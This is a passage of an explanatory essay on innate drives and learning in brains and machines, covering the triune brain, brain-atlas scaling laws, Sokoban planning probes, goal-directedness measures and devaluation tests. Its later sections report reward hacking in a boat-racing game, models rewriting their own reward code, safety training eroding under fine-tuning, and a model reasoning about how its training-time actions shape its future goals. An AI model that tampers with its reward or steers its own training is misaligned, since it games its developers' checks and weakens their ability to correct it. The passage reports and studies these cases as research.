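Dividing the brain into innate drives and a learning machine resembles the **triune brain**, the neuroscientist Paul MacLean's 1960s theory that the human brain consists of a reptilian core, a later emotional layer and a recent rational layer. The theory is wrong about evolution, because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three parts.

Byrnes agrees, and divides the brain by how its parts work rather than by their age. In his view, both subsystems are ancient, and even fruit flies have a version of each. He says the steering subsystem contains the drives behind compassion and curiosity as well as base urges. A desire such as getting out of debt depends on both subsystems, so he doesn't see them as rivals.

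Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, support the division with evidence from atlases of the mouse brain. Scientists had expected the cortex to contain a huge variety of cell types, perhaps as many as 1,000. The atlases instead showed the most variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, which have far fewer cells. Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law:

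number of cell types ∝ (number of neurons)ᵇ

Chen and Macosko report that the number of cell types in a region scales as the number of neurons to the power b, with b below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. For illustration, a region with ten times as many neurons would have only about twice as many cell types if b were 0.3, but about sixteen times as many if b were 1.2. They infer that evolution enlarges the learning subsystem by copying the same units, but adds new cell types to the steering subsystem for particular drives and reflexes.

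The atlases are good evidence that the two sets of regions are built differently. They don't show that the cortex starts out untrained, because genes could connect a few types of cell in very specific ways. They also don't show that the steering subsystem contains an elaborate reward function, because many of the specialised cells may control actions like swallowing. Swallowing is Chen and Macosko's own example, and it requires precise control of dozens of muscles in coordination with breathing. Their paper doesn't independently confirm Byrnes's theory, because they credit him with the idea of the two subsystems and thank him for help with the writing.

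Stimulating these regions provides more direct evidence. In rodents, activating particular groups of cells can cause thirst, itching or nausea, and people have reported despair and shame when doctors stimulated their midbrain or hypothalamus. This suggests that the regions can produce quite complex motives, but it doesn't suggest that thoughts normally activate the regions through Byrnes's predictors.

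Evidence from other animals makes parts of the theory more plausible. According to Asterisk, fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine cell, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so a brain can use more than one training signal. When a young songbird practises, its dopamine cells respond to how closely each note matches a song it memorised from an older bird, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the signals change and it stops correcting its song.

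The boundary between the two subsystems is less clear than their names suggest. Fighting and stress can strengthen connections to the hypothalamus, and mice that learn to ignore a looming disc store the change in the vLGN, which is outside the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum. Chen and Macosko accept that the steering subsystem can change, but compare such changes, for example in the strength of a drive, to updating a setting in a program. That comparison may fit the effects of fighting, but it fits the looming disc result less well, because those mice learned to suppress one response to one kind of stimulus.

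### Training desires too closely or too loosely

Even if innate rewards can produce values in this way, those values may later change. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes distinguishes between learning about the world and learning what to want. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes your beliefs but not your desires, whereas enjoying a new activity may make you want to do it again. As an agent keeps learning what to want, its desires match its reward function more closely, including any mistakes in it.

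Byrnes calls too much of this "over-sculpting". A machine rewarded for positive feedback might learn to force people to give that feedback. Chen and Macosko mention a program trained on a boat-racing game, which learned to circle and collect power-ups because this scored more than winning the race. They compare this to people eating refined sugar, which satisfies a drive that evolved to make them seek nutritious food.

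The obvious remedy is to stop changing the agent's desires at some point, but this can leave them under-sculpted. The agent's final desires then depend on which ones happened to form first, and they may be too vague to guide it in new situations. For example, a machine that values "human flourishing" might have to judge an action that fits some meanings of the phrase but not others. A person can imagine the new situation and draw again on their innate social reactions to see how they feel about it, but a machine without such reactions could not.

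People sometimes limit how rewards shape their desires. Byrnes, for example, avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. The risk of addiction also qualifies Pope and Turner's claim about the wire. Someone who wants juice might well refuse the wire, but if she tried it, she might learn to want it more than juice. Rats that could press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains did so until they were exhausted, ignoring food and water.

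Compassion needs a different safeguard, because people often think about friends who aren't there. If a friend's absence counted as a prediction error, the predictor for a person would gradually stop responding to the thought of that friend. Byrnes proposes that the predictor's learning rate is zero except when the innate detectors sense a real person, so it can respond to the thought of an absent friend without changing.

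He uses this to explain why most people would refuse to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea, even if nobody would find out. An agent that got negative reward only when caught would have no reason to refuse. A compassionate person finds the thought of the aliens suffering unpleasant whether or not anyone finds out. The same kind of protection can preserve a mistake. If just thinking of a spider sets off a strong reaction, that reaction seems to confirm the prediction, and a person may never learn that garden spiders are harmless.

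Some readers objected that Byrnes gives instinct too much credit, since for most of history people who saw slaves suffer every day had no objection to slavery. They argued that culture and the risk of punishment explain much of people's good behaviour. Byrnes agrees that indifference is common, but says his argument only requires that compassion be possible. He also thinks that people absorb culture largely because innate drives make them want to copy those they admire. If so, similar instincts have helped to sustain slavery in some societies and opposition to it in others, and giving a machine those instincts would not be enough to determine its values.

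## Whether trained machines make the same transition, from 2018

Byrnes's proposals mostly concern machines that nobody has built. Existing machines offer a more direct test of whether reward learning can lead to actions chosen for their outcomes. A programmer can start with a network that does nothing useful, train it with only a reward, then look inside it to see what it has learned.

### Plans from simple reward learning

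So far, "model-free" has described how an agent chooses, by looking up stored values. In machine learning, the term usually describes how programmers train a system. A model-free method adjusts a network's connections according to reward, without giving the network a separate model of the world to consult. A large network might still develop something like a model of its own if that earns more reward.

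In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind reported a result suggesting that trained machines can make the same transition. They trained a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one moment to the next, on many versions of a two-step choice task. Each first choice usually led to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and the places differed in how often they gave a reward.

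Suppose choice A usually leads to the left-hand place, but this time it leads an agent to the right-hand one, and the agent is rewarded there. An agent that only strengthens rewarded actions will choose A again, while one that takes into account where each choice usually leads will switch to B, the usual way to the right-hand place. Wang and colleagues' network behaved like the second agent, even after they had stopped changing its connections.

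This doesn't prove that the network was planning. It could have learned to recognise which place was giving rewards and to make a fixed response, such as choosing B whenever the right-hand place gave rewards, without predicting where B would lead.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Earlier researchers had found that this type of network did better with extra time to compute, which suggested planning, but the network might still have been following complicated rules of thumb.

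The investigation had three steps:

1. **Finding information about future moves.** For each square of the grid, Bush and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict which way the agent would next push a box off that square, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe saw only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for that square. These probes did far better than probes that saw the board itself, so the network must already have worked out much of what it was going to do.
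2. **Watching plans form.** Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows. These usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, which grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one puzzle the arrows first traced a short route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked.
3. **Changing the plans.** Bush and colleagues altered the network's activity to represent a different plan, and could steer the agent into carrying it out.

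The third step matters most, because a probe can detect information that a network never uses. Together, the steps are strong evidence that model-free training can produce planning. The plans also appeared at about the point in training when the network began to benefit from extra computing time.

However, planning how to reach an outcome is only part of goal-directed action. The network's only input is the board, so if a programmer made solved puzzles worthless, it could not detect this and would go on planning solutions until further training changed it. It has something like a belief about what its pushes do, but nothing that happens during play can change how much it values a solution.

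### Butlin on which machines are agents

Dretske required an inner state to come to cause behaviour through learning, partly because of what the state indicates. Butlin objects that an ordinary image classifier meets this standard without pursuing any goal. One example is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it guesses each picture's category, and an algorithm adjusts its connections to bring the guess closer to the correct label. It develops an internal state that occurs with pictures of pandas, and that state comes to cause the answer "panda" because it occurs with them.

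Butlin's explanation is that AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input, and the system's own output doesn't affect which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only a reward, and each action affects the situation the system faces next. A move in a video game may score nothing itself but still be valuable because it leads to a position where high scores are possible. Butlin argues that a system is an agent if it learned to produce its outputs through a process sensitive to this kind of value.

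On this view, whether a system is an agent depends on its history. Suppose someone records the moves of a game-playing network and trains a second network, by supervised learning, to copy them. Butlin would call only the first an agent, because the second network's training took no account of the moves' consequences. As with the two identical plovers, tests of their future behaviour might not reveal the difference. Butlin replies that an account based only on what happens at the moment of action has trouble distinguishing AlexNet from a game-playing network, since neither does much reasoning before it responds.

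Butlin's standard is also lower than the one for goal-directed action, as he acknowledges. A game-playing network that relies on stored values counts as an agent, although it would fail a devaluation test. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that systems that use a model to search ahead can go further and do what may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

Language models are a harder case because developers train them in both ways. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. Its predictions don't affect which text it sees next. Butlin therefore denies that a model with only this training is an agent, even though each word it writes when people use it becomes part of its next input.

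Developers then usually train the model further with rewards. Butlin doesn't say whether this makes it an agent, and under his theory the answer depends on what counts as one output. If the output is a whole reply, which receives a score and ends the exchange, the training resembles learning to choose between slot machines. Butlin says that this kind of learning doesn't make a system an agent, because its choices don't change the situation. If each word is an output, early words affect both the later ones and the final score, so the model qualifies as an agent.

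The answer is clearer when a model takes many steps in a software environment and is rewarded only for the result. Opening the right file is then valuable only for what it makes possible, so a model that learns to do this meets Butlin's condition, at least for the behaviour this training shaped.

### Measuring how far a model pursues its goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure whether a model uses the abilities it has. A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply it, so they compared its performance with the best that its abilities would allow:

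goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were inaccurate. Everitt and colleagues also tested the model's measuring separately, then simulated a builder that made measurement errors of the same size and always used the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's average 17, and the model's own average 16.5. The model beats random towers by 1.5 centimetres and the simulated builder beats them by 2, so the model scores 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75.

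Most of the eight models did not get a full score on this task. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but carried on without doing so. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the results are more useful for judging the metric than for judging current models.

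A model can have goals and still score low. Its developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, for example, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such a goal could conflict with careful measuring. A habit could also produce a high score, because a well-practised habit can make full use of an ability. Everitt and colleagues contrast goal-directed behaviour with habits and reflexes, but their formula doesn't distinguish goal-directed behaviour from either. They also found that some weaker models kept measuring because the models were stuck in a loop.

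The closest they came to devaluing the outcome was telling one model that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Its performance fell, but this is weak evidence that the model had been working for the outcome, because the remark also suggests making less effort.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that moved through simple mazes towards a marked square. It made more wrong moves in larger and more complicated mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and opened the door every time.

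Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key on 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model collected that key on 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal on 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same maze without a key.

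The model's pursuit of the key resembles a pigeon's attraction to a light that signals grain, but the comparison is loose, and Arghal and colleagues don't make it. The pigeons came to approach the light because grain had repeatedly followed it. The model's instructions explained what keys and doors do, and keys are usually worth having in the stories and games described in its training text, so it may have gone for the key because it misjudged the task.

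Arghal and colleagues also used probes on the model's internal activity and found a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal, and plans several moves long. After the model had reasoned in writing, its internal activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move. These findings support the idea that the model used information about the goal's location, but finding a plan with a probe is weaker evidence than changing the plan, as Bush and colleagues did.

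### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the observer?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows how well an observer's model fits a system, and a different model might fit equally well.

One of their examples is a mouse running towards cheese. It may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or something to stop its hunger. Its path is the same in each case, so an observer who sees only the path must decide how to describe the goal. In a maze with no cheese, a measure based on the best possible behaviour also can't distinguish a mouse wandering at random from one doing its best to find cheese, because every path is equally good for getting it.

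These are good reasons not to infer a goal from a single pattern of behaviour. But the devaluation experiments address part of the problem. When rats stopped working for one food and continued to work for another, they couldn't have been working just for food in general. An experimenter can rule out descriptions of a goal that predict different behaviour, though not every possible description.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier trained to identify a network's task from its connections did no better than chance. They think this is because different networks can pursue the same goal in very different ways.

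This is a problem for anyone who hopes to build a universal goal detector. It matters less for the Sokoban study, which examined one network's activity while it worked and then changed that activity to see what the agent would do.

### A devaluation experiment for machines

The most direct way to compare a machine with a rat would be to give the machine the same test as the rat. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose such an experiment in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* but have not run it.

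Two identical copies of a language-model agent would learn, through rewards, which response to give to each cue. One would train briefly and the other for much longer. The experimenters would then devalue one of the outcomes, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the copies that it was now worthless. Finally, they would present the cues again without feedback.

If the agent stopped responding for the worthless outcome, that would be evidence of goal-directed action. Schulz and Scheuber are more interested in what it would mean if the agent continued. Compulsive behaviour in people could be due to weak goal-directed control or to excessively strong habits, and they want to compare these two explanations, which predict different results.

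| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excessively strong habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | The agent ignores the devaluation after both | The agent ignores it only after long training |
| Test whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome | It knows this poorly | It knows this well |
| Silence the pathway from the cue to the response | It still ignores the devaluation | It responds to the devaluation again |

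The third test resembles the mouse experiment in which silencing part of the striatum made behaviour sensitive to devaluation again. It is the most informative test for a language model, because the model's training text already describes how habits work. A model that kept responding after devaluation only when its training had been long might be reproducing the pattern described in that text.

To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber would give an untrained copy of the agent a written account of the training. If the copy behaved the same way, the behaviour wouldn't show that training had produced a habit. Silencing a pathway avoids the problem because it changes the network without changing its input. But this requires an agent whose habits and goal-directed control depend on separate components, which Schulz and Scheuber say current designs rarely allow.

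Researchers can copy a network exactly, so they can train it both briefly and at length from the same starting point, which they can't do with a rat. In a related experiment, Schulz used sixteen pairs of identical small language models. Both models in a pair performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on its actions. In every pair, that model later learned a new task faster. This suggests that control over rewards can affect later learning, but it doesn't show that the models acted in order to get the rewards.

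### A navigation agent with built-in attractions

Other researchers have designed machines to combine the kinds of learning found in animals. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) simulated four robots searching a building for a radio transmitter. Doorways could lead to a clear signal, but in some areas the robots lost GPS and became unsure of their position.

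Each robot had a model-free learner, a planner that replayed remembered moves, and a classical-conditioning system that gave each location a value, V. It chose between moves by comparing their scores:

score of a move = value from the first two learners + pull

The pull was positive for a move into a doorway from a place without a clear signal, negative for a move into an area without GPS, and zero for any other move. When it wasn't zero, its strength was the size of V. Suppose V is 5, the robot is in a place without a clear signal, and the learners give a value of 2 to entering a doorway and 4 to walking past it. Adding the pull gives scores of 7 and 4, so the robot will probably enter.

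Robots with this pull learned faster than robots without it and avoided the areas with no GPS. In the full system, the robots' performance settled after about 200 of the 1,200 training runs, and they ended up relying on the planner less than similar robots without the pull. Shan and colleagues explain that the pull kept the robots out of places where the model-free learner made large errors, which made that learner more reliable.

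The researchers themselves describe the rewards for doorways and the penalties for areas without GPS as innate tendencies, and they compare a low battery to hunger. But the robots' "hunger" works more like Hull's single drive than like the need for a particular food. It combines low battery and elapsed time into one number, M, and makes choices more consistent by multiplying all the scores by 1 + M. With half the battery and half the time gone, M is 0.4, so every score is 1.4 times as large.

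The experiment shows that built-in attractions can help a learner when they point the right way, but not how a robot could get from instinct to preference, because Shan and colleagues set the rewards and assumed that the robots had already learned what the cues predicted. The formula also uses only the size of V, so a doorway would attract a robot even if V became negative. If doorways were traps, these robots might keep approaching them, like the pigeons that kept pecking when it lost them grain.

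### Does learning change where a machine started?

Learning can change an animal's innate responses, but the evidence that it changes innate rewards is weaker. Responses and rewards are easier to tell apart in machines. A machine's **policy**, the rule that turns situations into actions, depends on the network's connections, which training changes. The reward function is usually separate from the network, and ordinary training doesn't change it, just as nothing Ackley and Littman's creatures learned could change the evaluator they inherited.

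A machine might still change its reward function through its own actions. Schulz and Scheuber describe a 2024 study in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on tasks where they could get the reward without doing the work. In rare cases, the models later rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward. This is different from acquiring a new taste, because the models' policy changed first and then led them to interfere with the reward.

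A language model's pretrained behaviour is another possible counterpart of instinct, because later training starts from it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, took models that had been trained to behave safely and trained them further on a small amount of other data. The models' safe behaviour deteriorated quickly at first, then more slowly once they were close to their pretrained behaviour. This tendency to revert was stronger in larger models and in those pretrained on more data.

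Ji and colleagues explain this by the amount of data in each stage. Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing all its training data, and predicts that a small disturbance will affect the stages in inverse proportion to their size:

amount of pretraining data × loss of fit to it ≈ amount of safety data × loss of fit to it

If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the model's fit to the safety data should worsen 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining data to a stiff spring and the safety data to a weak spring joined to its end. Pulling on the pair stretches the weak spring much further.

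The theory simplifies training by treating the model as if it learned from all the data together. Developers train in stages, and the most recent stage might be expected to have more influence. The experiments provide more direct support, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises two of their findings. It was easier to train models to reverse their safety training than to train them to behave safely in the first place, and models with more safety training behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when trained on harmful examples. The paper also proposes that the examples most at odds with a model's current answers do the most to push it back towards its behaviour before safety training.

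This looks like what happened with the Brelands' pigs, whose trained behaviour gave way to rooting. But Ji and colleagues use "resist" as a metaphor, comparing models to springs, and they don't compare pretrained behaviour to instinct. A model learns that behaviour from human writing, so it isn't innate in the sense used here. The pigs also drifted while carrying coins still earned them food, whereas the models changed because someone trained them on something else.

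The mice that learned to ignore a looming shadow are a closer comparison in one respect, because learning suppressed their old response without erasing it. The response returned without any relearning as soon as researchers silenced the learned inhibition. The language models needed some new training to recover their old behaviour, but so little that much of it had probably survived. Still, none of a model's connections are permanently fixed, and enough training could presumably change the pretrained behaviour too.

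Machines may also be able to influence their own training in a way that rats cannot. In October 2026, the safety organisation Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. It reported that GLM-5.3, a language model, occasionally reasoned unprompted about how its actions during training would affect future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

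Training strengthens some of the things a model does, so a model can change what it later becomes by acting differently during training. Shard theorists expect that a person can similarly protect what they want by refusing a rewarding brain stimulus that would change it. A rat can't protect its preferences this way, because it presumably doesn't know that pressing a lever today will make it more likely to press tomorrow.

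Schulz and Scheuber's warning applies here too. People have written a lot about machines that try to protect their goals from training, and a language model may reproduce that reasoning without having a goal to protect. But if the reasoning changes what the model does, it can affect the outcome of training whether or not the model has such a goal.
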